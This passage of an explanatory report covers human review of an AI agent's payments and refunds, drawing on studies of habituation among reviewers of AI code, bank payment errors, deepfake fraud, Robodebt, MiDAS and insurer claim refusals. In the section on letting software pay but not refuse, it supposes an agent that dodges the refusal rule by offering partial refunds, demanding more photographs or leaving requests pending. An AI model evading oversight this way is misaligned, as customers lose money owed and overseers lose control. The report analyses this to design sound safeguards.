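Turan excludes fields where someone can eventually establish the truth, such as banking fraud. In those fields, Turan argues, a company should measure the software and the person against the known outcomes and use whichever predicts better. Fennick can eventually establish the truth about most of its errors, since a delivery record can show how many pans arrived. But it may learn the truth only after it has paid, so it still has to decide beforehand which payments the manager should review.

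Only the dependence of r on the threshold carries over. Fennick's formula treats r, the catch rate, as fixed, but a lower threshold sends the manager more invoices and may reduce the rate for all of them. Suppose she tires as Turan's reviewer does, has already passed her capacity, and has ten $9,000 invoices left to review. If Fennick puts one more small invoice ahead of them, the manager's catch rate on each of the ten falls by two percentage points. Without review, Fennick would expect to lose $27 on each, so the drop costs it 54 cents an invoice, or $5.40 in total. Reviewing the small invoice therefore costs $11.40 instead of $6.

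Reviewing the small invoice last would avoid that extra cost. It makes sense for Fennick to sort the manager's approval queue by expected loss, highest first. Fennick should also spread the work across the month. Two hundred invoices a month is only about ten per working day, but if most arrive in the last two days, the manager may face a hundred in a day.

### Approvals of AI-written code

The best field evidence on whether people check less carefully over time comes from programming. AI agents now propose changes to shared software projects, and a person reviews each proposal before it becomes part of the program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of such proposals on the code-sharing site GitHub during about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten proposals.

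Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Both figures are low because reviewers may also leave comments without approving or rejecting. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

The rate of change requests fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of reviews to 5.6% in the last. Yu and colleagues also give these two figures for the first and second halves, but their breakdown by tenths averages about 9% for the first half and 7% for the second, so the fall between halves was probably smaller than they reported.

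Reviewers may have become careless, or the code may have improved. Developers updated all four of the main agents during 2025, so improvement is a serious possibility. Yu and colleagues ran several tests relevant to this possibility.

The proposed changes stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't simply approving shorter ones. However, the changes may have been better written.

Yu and colleagues also compared the AI proposals with those of human programmers in the same projects. Approval of AI code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. An improvement in the AI code could also explain this pattern.

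A third test separated the effect of each reviewer's experience from that of the date. Approvals rose mainly with the number of AI proposals a person had already reviewed. If better code were the cause, they should have risen with the date, whoever was reviewing. This result is the strongest evidence for habituation, although experience and the date advance together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews with which to distinguish their effects.

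Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only gained justified confidence in the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. They may be right, but reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good.

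Habituation seems likely to explain some of the rise, but Yu and colleagues can't say how much because they had no direct measure of code quality. Fennick would have the same difficulty with its approval log. If the finance manager held four payments in January and only one in June, the log wouldn't show whether the agent had improved or she had stopped checking.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

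In August 2020, Citibank sent about $900 million by mistake after three people had approved the transaction. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how it happened in its ruling on the case, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

In 2016, the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders, which it didn't have to repay until September 2023. Citibank administered the loan, collecting money from Revlon and passing it on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, some of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the $7.8 million in interest they had earned so far.

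Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank. Unless they did so correctly, Flexcube would send it to the lenders.

According to the trial court's findings, staff had to change three fields to keep the principal in the bank. The employee who entered the transaction changed only the one labelled "principal". Under Citibank's three-person "six-eye" procedure, a second employee then checked the entry and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Both also believed that changing the one field was enough.

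The two reviewers shared the misunderstanding that had produced the entry, so a third reviewer with the same belief would probably have approved it too. If each had independently caught 70% of errors, this one would have had a 9% chance of getting past both. They also had little time, since Revlon's money arrived at 4:54 p.m. and the transfers went out at around six.

A much simpler check, comparing the amount received with the amount going out, would have caught the mistake without requiring any understanding of Flexcube's settings. Revlon had sent enough money to cover the interest, and Citibank was about to send out more than a hundred times as much.

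Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned their share, but the managers of the others refused to return about $500 million. They had good reason to want to keep it, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and the loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

In 2021, the trial court let the lenders keep the money. Under a New York rule known as discharge for value, a creditor that receives a mistaken payment of money it is owed can sometimes keep it. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022 and sent the case back. It held that the rule didn't protect these lenders, because the loan wasn't yet due and they had notice of the mistake. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the circumstances were unusual enough for the recipients to have suspected an error (Law360, 2022). The total arriving in their accounts was a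 clearer sign of the mistake than the field labelled "principal" had been to the three people at Citibank.

Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The dispute had lasted more than two years. Lake (2025) reports in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that the episode led to a $400 million fine from a US banking regulator.

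### A credit of $81 trillion

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a much larger mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The money never left the bank. The incident became public in February 2025. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (The Irish Times, 2025) takes its account from the Financial Times, which had seen an internal report.

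A check for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

A second official checked the transaction and approved it for processing the next morning, although the amount was nearly 300 billion times too large. Neither report explains how the official missed the error. Someone who approves a routine correction may look at the customer and the reason for the payment but give little attention to the amount, particularly on a screen they rarely see.

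A third employee, who hadn't reviewed the transaction, caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit. This person noticed that something was wrong with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later. Citigroup told Lake that it could not have executed a payment of that size, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving.

Those other controls matter because the error wasn't isolated. Citigroup had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and ten in 2024, meaning that it processed the wrong amount but was able to recover the money. A hard limit would stop extremely large payments without relying on anyone to notice them. It wouldn't catch a $2,800 invoice that should have been for $280, which is the size of mistake Fennick is more likely to make.

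### The approver as the target

The approvers at Citibank were careless or confused, but at the engineering firm Arup, a fraudster deceived the person who authorised the release of the money. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account of the Arup case without naming the company.

In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer at his firm's UK head office, inviting him to a video conference about confidential transactions. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after joining a call with what seemed to be the finance chief and other colleagues.

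The other people on the video call were all fake. The police believe the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so the fake participants could not have answered questions. The fraudsters soon ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions through a messaging app. According to the South China Morning Post, the employee authorised 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts over about a week. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

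A lower approval threshold wouldn't have helped, because a person was already authorising every payment. He approved all 15 transfers because of the same false belief, so his approvals weren't 15 separate checks. All his evidence came from the fraudsters until he called head office, and that call exposed the fraud because they didn't control what head office told him.

The apparent rank of the person asking probably mattered too. Cymek mentions interviews with hospital staff about double-checking drug doses, where one risk was a tendency to defer to authority. An employee who believes the finance chief has ordered an urgent and secret payment may hesitate to delay it for a phone call. If company rules require the call for every such payment, he doesn't have to decide whether to risk offending his boss by making it.

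### What a reviewer needs

Fennick's approval screen should show the invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse record next to the payment details, so that the manager can compare the payment with records the agent doesn't control. Links to the documents would be less useful, because she may not open them on a busy day.

It also helps if she works out the answer before seeing the agent's. For the pans, she would read that 280 had arrived at $28 each and enter $7,840, and the software would compare her figure with the agent's. This is close to double entry, in which someone types the same data twice and a program looks for differences. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on the design of number-entry systems, cites experiments in which checking by eye left 30 times as many errors as double entry. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of clinical trial records,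 notes that double entry works better whatever the clerk's skill.

Those results concern typing errors, so the advantage is probably smaller when the mistake is in deciding what Fennick owes. Recalculation also fails if the manager and the agent start from the same inaccurate document. If the warehouse record wrongly lists 300 pans, both will get $8,400.

Recalculating takes longer, so Fennick has to decide which invoices to recalculate. Suppose it takes eight minutes instead of five and increases the catch rate from 70% to 90%. At $48 an hour, the manager's time then costs $6.40 instead of $4. Including the unchanged $2 cost of delay, a review costs $8.40 instead of $6. The extra $2.40 is worth spending on invoices above $4,000. The quicker review is better for those between $2,860 and $4,000.

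Either figure holds only if the manager actually spends the time. The software can record how long she had each request open, and a run of ten-second approvals would suggest that she isn't reading the documents. Sending her fewer requests or giving her an afternoon free of other work may fix this. Warning her to be more careful is unlikely to help if nobody could review the queue properly.

She also needs the authority to refuse. If Fennick judges her on how many suppliers it pays on time, every payment she holds counts against her. If the buyer who ordered the goods is her superior, she may approve an invoice she doubts. Fennick can make refusal easier by letting her hold a payment without fully explaining why, and by leaving a request on hold if nobody responds. The same conditions apply to reviewers of insurance and benefit decisions, though for them the easy mistake may be to approve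 the denial of a valid claim.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. With rotation, Fennick's invoices would go to someone who hasn't just approved several hundred similar ones, but that person would know less about the suppliers. Rotation may not be practical at a company with one finance manager and one director.

### Planted test errors

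To find out how many errors its reviewers catch, Fennick needs a set of payments it already knows are wrong. Only about one wrong invoice a month is above the threshold, so collecting 40 real ones would take more than three years, and Fennick might never find out about the ones the manager missed.

Airports face the same problem with weapons in luggage. Cymek describes how airports insert fake images of threats into the X-rays that screeners examine. Screeners then see threats more often, which makes them better at finding real ones.

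Fennick could add four false payment requests a month to the manager's queue. One might have a changed digit in the bank account number, and another might bill for goods that never arrived. This would raise the share of wrong payments in the queue from 0.5% to about 2.5%, and would cost $24 a month in review time plus the work of preparing the requests. The software has to block each false request permanently, so that no money moves if she approves it.

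After ten months, she has seen 40 planted errors. If she caught 28 of them, her measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. Fennick's threshold could then reasonably be anywhere between about $2,440 and $3,640. This range is wide, but the company previously had no evidence for its assumed 70% catch rate. If she had caught only ten, Fennick would know that her review was catching about a quarter of the errors it was meant to catch.

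If the test errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured detection rate will be too high. The person who prepares the tests should copy mistakes that Fennick or similar companies have really made, and vary them so that the manager can't learn to recognise a test. Separate results for each type of error are more useful than a single average, because a reviewer may notice nearly every duplicate invoice but miss almost every altered account number. With four tests a month, though, it would take years to measure the rate for each type precisely.

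Fennick should tell the manager that the tests exist but not when they will come. If it runs them only in the first week of each quarter, it will measure how carefully she works that week. It should also count how many correct payments she holds. If a missed test could cost her a bonus, her safest response would be to hold any payment that looked slightly unusual. Her catch rate would rise, but suppliers would wait for money they were owed.

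Planted errors would probably not have exposed the problem at Citibank, because whoever wrote the tests would have had to know that Flexcube needed changes to three fields. Anyone there who knew that could have told the team. To catch errors that nobody has thought of, Fennick needs checks that don't depend on understanding the transaction, such as comparing the total about to leave the bank with the total expected for that day.

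## Automated claims decisions and the people who signed them

An approval gate on payments can't stop an agent from wrongly refusing a refund, even with a one-dollar threshold, because the agent sends no money when it refuses.

The break-even formula fails here too. Suppose a shopper returns a $60 saucepan on time and the agent wrongly rejects the return as late. Fennick keeps $60 it owes her. If a reviewer catches the mistake, Fennick pays $6 for the review and $60 for the refund, so its accounts show it $66 worse off for having checked. If nobody checks, Fennick may lose her as a customer, but that loss takes time to appear and is hard to trace to one refusal.

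A threshold for refusals has to count the claimant's loss instead. If q is the chance that a refusal is wrong, and h is the harm to the claimant for each dollar withheld, a review is worth its cost when the refused amount exceeds

c / (r·q·h)

Fennick's review costs $6 and catches 70% of wrong refusals, and one refusal in ten is wrong, so the threshold is about $86 if h is 1. If the shopper also spends an evening arguing with customer service, h might be 3, and the threshold falls to about $29. But h varies enormously between people. One family can lose its home after losing $300 of unemployment benefit, while another barely notices.

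The best-documented wrong refusals come from benefit offices and health insurers, whose software was older and simpler than an agent built on a language model. These cases are still useful evidence about approval gates because people handled or signed many of the decisions.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify fraud. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* traces the system to the recession that began in 2008. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The state wanted software to find fraud and recover money. A limit on outgoing payments doesn't apply to such a system, because its mistakes bring money in.

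Many of the findings rested on average weekly wages calculated from employers' quarterly reports, although people claimed benefit by the week. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and claimed benefit for the other eight. Spread over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked through all eight weeks and hidden it. Under Michigan law at the time, the penalty for fraud could reach four times the overpayment, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt. According to Carr, the state garnished people's wages and seized their tax refunds, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

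The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
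| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

People had appealed in only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total. An agency that relied only on appeals to find its errors would therefore have missed most of them.

Carr gives the system's error rate as 93%, a figure the Detroit Free Press reported in January 2017. It comes from the first part of the review, in which the agency rechecked 22,427 computer-only findings and reversed 20,965. If those cases are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, which brought the overall rate down to 85%.

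The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to defraud anyone, so neither figure is the share of people who owed nothing. The agency also reversed some cases for lack of proof. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency dropped cases that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many were slow to do. A reversal means the agency could not support an accusation of fraud, and it had already acted on many of those accusations.

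In the table, the error rate is 85% for cases the computer settled alone and 44% for cases it referred to an investigator, but nobody assigned the cases at random. The referred cases may have involved stronger evidence of fraud, or claimants who had answered the agency's letters. The investigators may have helped a lot, or the computer may have been right more often in the cases it referred.

Even without a comparison, the 44% is informative because investigators had handled all of those cases and the agency still issued about 9,900 unsupported findings. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. Averaged wages accounted for 72%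 of those reversals. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision.

Most of these errors therefore came from a rule that both the staff and the software applied. An investigator who checked the arithmetic carefully would have found it correct. Reversals for every other reason amounted to about 13% of the cases rechecked, so dropping that rule might have prevented more wrong findings than making the investigators more diligent. Citibank's three approvers had a similar problem, since they all shared a mistaken belief about the software.

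In August 2015 the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, nearly nine years after they sued.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake, but averaged income over a longer period. Its welfare office, Centrelink, pays benefits each fortnight and reduces them according to what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show what each employer paid a person over the year, but not when the person earned it. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government spread that total evenly over the period of employment. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported, the government could claim a debt.

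This example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit rule. A casual worker stays on one employer's payroll all year but has shifts for only half of it. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | What happened | What the average implies |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earns A$2,000 each, claims nothing | Earns A$1,000 each |
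| Last 13 fortnights | Earns nothing, correctly receives A$550 each | Earns A$1,000 each, so is due only A$125 |
| Debt | None | 13 × A$425 = A$5,525 |

The worker reported every dollar in the right fortnight and still appears to owe A$5,525. The method works for someone with a steady wage, but people who move on and off benefits rarely have one.

Centrelink had used tax data for years to choose which cases to investigate. An officer would then look into the discrepancy between the tax data and the income the person had reported, and could ask the employer for pay records before claiming a debt. Robodebt, which the government piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, removed most of that work. Software sent a letter asking the person to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier, and used their average income if they didn't. Centrelink went from starting about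 20,000 of these cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way had no proper legal basis. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100. A rule that sent every debt above A$5,000 to an officer could easily have let most of these debts through without review, much as the refund fault stayed below the larger retailer's threshold.

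The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, to the government's refunds. In July 2023 the report of a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

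Bringing back Centrelink's officers would have helped only if they could reject the averaged income figure. Michigan's investigators had a role in their cases, but many applied the averaging rule anyway. Centrelink's earlier officers were a better safeguard because they could find out from someone outside the office how much a person was paid each fortnight.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the period, which would take about 40 hours.

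Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If that pairing isn't on an approved list, the system marks the claim for refusal. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

PxDx removed an accidental protection for small claims by making refusals cost almost nothing. Refusing a claim by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to review it. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it had cost Cigna less to pay for cheap treatments than to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That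 saving, roughly $135 per refusal, was too small to justify a manual review, but PxDx took only about a second of a doctor's time.

For patients, by contrast, appealing a refusal can take more effort than the money seems worth. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so the refusals would stand for the other 95% even if every appeal succeeded.

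Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna put the number at about 50 and said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the system. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for the refused amount. Cigna also said that PxDx only matches codes and doesn't use artificial intelligence.

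These points reduce the likely harm, but most of them don't address how Cigna's doctors reviewed the remaining 6%. If the 94% figure also held in 2022, 300,000 refusals would mean about five million claims in two months, so a very large number of claims could be refused carelessly even with a high approval rate. A patient whose file nobody opened is affected the same way whether or not the software counts as AI. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in Becker's Payer Issues, does report the company's statement that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. But the former doctor also described batches of 50, and at 1.2 seconds per claim, a full batch takes one minute.

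Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna promised members a decision by a medical director but let an algorithm decide instead. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, because they were the ones using the software. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read its own plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

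The ruling let some of the patients pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to follow the terms of the health plans it administers and that it broke California's unfair competition law. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he allowed them to try again. As Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out, a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

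Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx. Cigna produced a sworn statement that it sends a particular letter after every PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Cigna had evidently refused Kisting-Leung's claim for a $198 ultrasound in some other way. A claimant who doesn't know how a company reached its decision will struggle to challenge the method.

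Cigna filed its formal answer in May 2025. In August 2026 the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss a fourth patient, Abdulhussein Abbas, leaving two of the original six named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action about PxDx was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people. The parties had proposed that Cigna respond in January 2027.

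### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

A suit against UnitedHealth concerns much larger sums for each patient. Payerchin reported in November 2023, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the suit could involve thousands of people in 21 states. They had Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people.

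The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The fullest recent account is *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They allege that the algorithm ended his coverage.

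According to the newsletter, internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. The newsletter also reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the newsletter is right, a person took part in these decisions but had little freedom to disagree with the tool.

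The 90% error rate that news stories often attribute to the software comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, because the patients who appeal may be those with the strongest cases, or only those with a relative able to fight for them.

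The 0.2% figure is doubtful as well. The Cigna complaint cites a study for the same figure, but that study covers a different kind of insurance, the plans that Americans buy on public marketplaces. Among all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Even at that rate, insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten, and nobody tested the 88% that patients did not appeal.

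When the suit began, UnitedHealth said the tool helps staff plan care and doesn't decide coverage. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) reports that the insurer denied using the tool, and that the patients have no equivalent of Cigna's letters to show whether it did. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let part of the case go ahead. As in the Cigna case, the ruling does not establish the allegations, and UnitedHealth is still defending the suit.

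### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

California's legislature responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the matter may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

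Several states followed with their own limits on automated refusals. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", though insurers may use them for administrative support and to detect fraud. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care. Under Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, an algorithm may not be the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona's law took effect in July 2026 and requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

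These laws differ in how they would treat a doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds.

| Law | What it requires | Would the signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California before 2025 | A licensed clinician makes the refusal | Cigna argued that it would; the judge disagreed |
| California SB 1120 | The clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Texas | Software plays no part in making the refusal | Probably not, if software selected the claim |
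| Maryland | The AI tool itself doesn't refuse | An insurer could argue that the doctor refused |
| Nebraska | The algorithm isn't the only basis | An insurer could argue that the doctor's approval is another basis |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each case with independent judgment | No |

California already reserved medical refusals for clinicians when Cigna's doctors were allegedly signing them in bulk (first row). Judge Drozd applied that older clause and wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm. SB 1120 makes his conclusion easier to reach because it requires the reviewer to consider the patient's medical history, which can't be done without opening it. European data protection law raises a similar question because it restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

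Even with a clearer prohibition, a doctor can still sign a refusal without reading the file. An insurer's software will accept a click after one second unless designed not to, and the patient receives the same letter whether or not the doctor read anything. Leaked spreadsheets showed the public how quickly Cigna's doctors were signing. None of the requirements in the table sets a minimum review time, and doctors could easily evade one by leaving files open. A more useful rule would require the insurer to record which documents the doctor opened and what in them supported the refusal, and would let a regulator inspect a random sample of those records.

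The laws also do not apply to many refusals. Amanda Bredlow, one of the patients in the Cigna case, had her claim refused because of a "missing or invalid" procedure code. A law about medical necessity may not cover a paperwork reason like that. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle claims. Federal law largely exempts these employer-funded plans from state insurance rules.

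### Letting software pay but not refuse

Under these laws, software may approve a claim alone, but only a person may refuse one. The same principle applies well beyond medicine. Michigan adopted it for fraud findings in 2015, and Allianz does something similar when it sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers.

The argument for it depends on who can correct each mistake. A company that wrongly pays a claim bears the loss and has the records to look for a pattern. When it wrongly refuses a claim, the loss falls on a claimant who sees only their own case and may not know they can appeal. The company also has little financial reason to look for wrong refusals, so a rule has to give it one.

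For the rule to work, "refuse" must include anything that leaves a person with less than they claimed. Otherwise Fennick's agent could offer $20 on a $60 refund, ask for a fourth photograph or leave the request pending, and never formally refuse it. California's wording, "deny, delay, or modify", covers these cases well. Taking money back must also count as refusing, because MiDAS and Robodebt did most of their damage that way.

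Suppose Fennick's agent would refuse 400 refund requests a month. Having a person review them all costs $2,400, at $6 each. If 40 of the refusals are wrong and those refunds average $60, reviewers who catch 70% of the errors return $1,680 to shoppers. The rule costs more than it returns unless each dollar withheld does more than a dollar's worth of harm, as it often does when a customer has to chase a company for their own money. The case for the rule is much stronger for unemployment benefit, where the sums are larger and people depend on them.

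The rule also lets some fraud through. For a $40 claim, a $6 review that catches 70% of false claims is worth its cost to Fennick only if the chance of fraud is above about 21%. Below that, the agent should pay, and Fennick will lose money on some of those claims. Letting software refuse them instead would be worse, because at a 20% chance of fraud it would turn away four honest shoppers for every dishonest one.

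Fraudsters can do more harm by overwhelming the reviewers. If someone submits 2,000 fake breakage claims in a month and the agent suspects all of them, reviewing them costs Fennick $12,000 and takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Honest shoppers whose claims also need review then wait behind the fakes. Fennick could reduce the delay by paying any claim under $50 that nobody has reviewed within five working days. It could cap the total it pays this way so that a flood of fakes can't exploit the deadline.

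It could also let a person refuse many claims at once. This is defensible only when the fact the claims share is enough to decide every one of them. If the same photograph appears in all 2,000 claims, a reviewer who looks at it and confirms the match has good reason to refuse them all, because one photograph can't show 2,000 different broken dishes. Cigna's doctors allegedly refused claims in batches too, based on a mismatch between two codes, but such a mismatch doesn't settle whether a particular patient needed a test, and Van Terheyden did need his.

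By Cigna's account, PxDx nominally followed the asymmetric rule already, with software paying the claims that matched and a physician reviewing the rest. But the person making the refusal must have the time, evidence and authority to reach a different answer, and a company can test that. Fennick could plant valid claims among the proposed refusals and count how many its reviewers approve. It could also have someone outside the refunds team recheck 100 randomly chosen refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If 10 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. Michigan's agency did a similar check of its fraud findings, but only after accusing nearly 50,000 people.

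## Changes to payment terms and bank details

Fennick's agent can lose the company money without paying or refusing anyone. If it changes the bank account in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account, even if the amount is right, the order is real and the supplier is on the allowlist. A single edit to the due date in a customer's record likewise changes when Fennick gets paid for every later order.

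A threshold can only apply to such a change once someone has worked out what the change costs.

### Putting a price on new terms

Suppose a restaurant chain buys $2 million of kitchenware a year from Fennick, pays after 30 days and asks for 60. Prices and sales stay the same, but at any moment the chain now owes another 30 days' worth of purchases, which is $2,000,000 × 30/365, or about $164,400. Fennick has to fund that itself. If it borrows at 8%, the change costs about $13,150 a year:

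annual cost = yearly sales × (extra days / 365) × interest rate

The cost recurs until someone changes the terms back. Over three years it comes to about $39,450, nearly 14 times Fennick's $2,860 threshold. The chain might also go bankrupt while it owes the extra money. If the chance of that is 2% a year and Fennick would recover nothing, this risk adds $3,290 a year to the expected loss. The chance may well be higher, because a shortage of cash is a common reason to ask for more time.

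Other concessions need slightly different sums.

| Change | What Fennick gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days instead of 30 for the restaurant chain | Interest on $164,400 | $13,150 a year |
| 2% off if the chain pays in 10 days instead of 30 | $40,000 in discounts, less $8,600 in interest saved | $31,400 a year |
| 12 monthly instalments on a $12,000 debt | Interest on a balance that shrinks over the year | $520 |
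| Credit limit of $50,000 instead of $20,000 | A 3% chance of losing an extra $30,000 | $900 a year |

A 2% discount costs more than twice as much as a month's delay in payment, though it sounds smaller. Fennick would give up 2% to get its money 20 days sooner, which is like borrowing at 37% a year.

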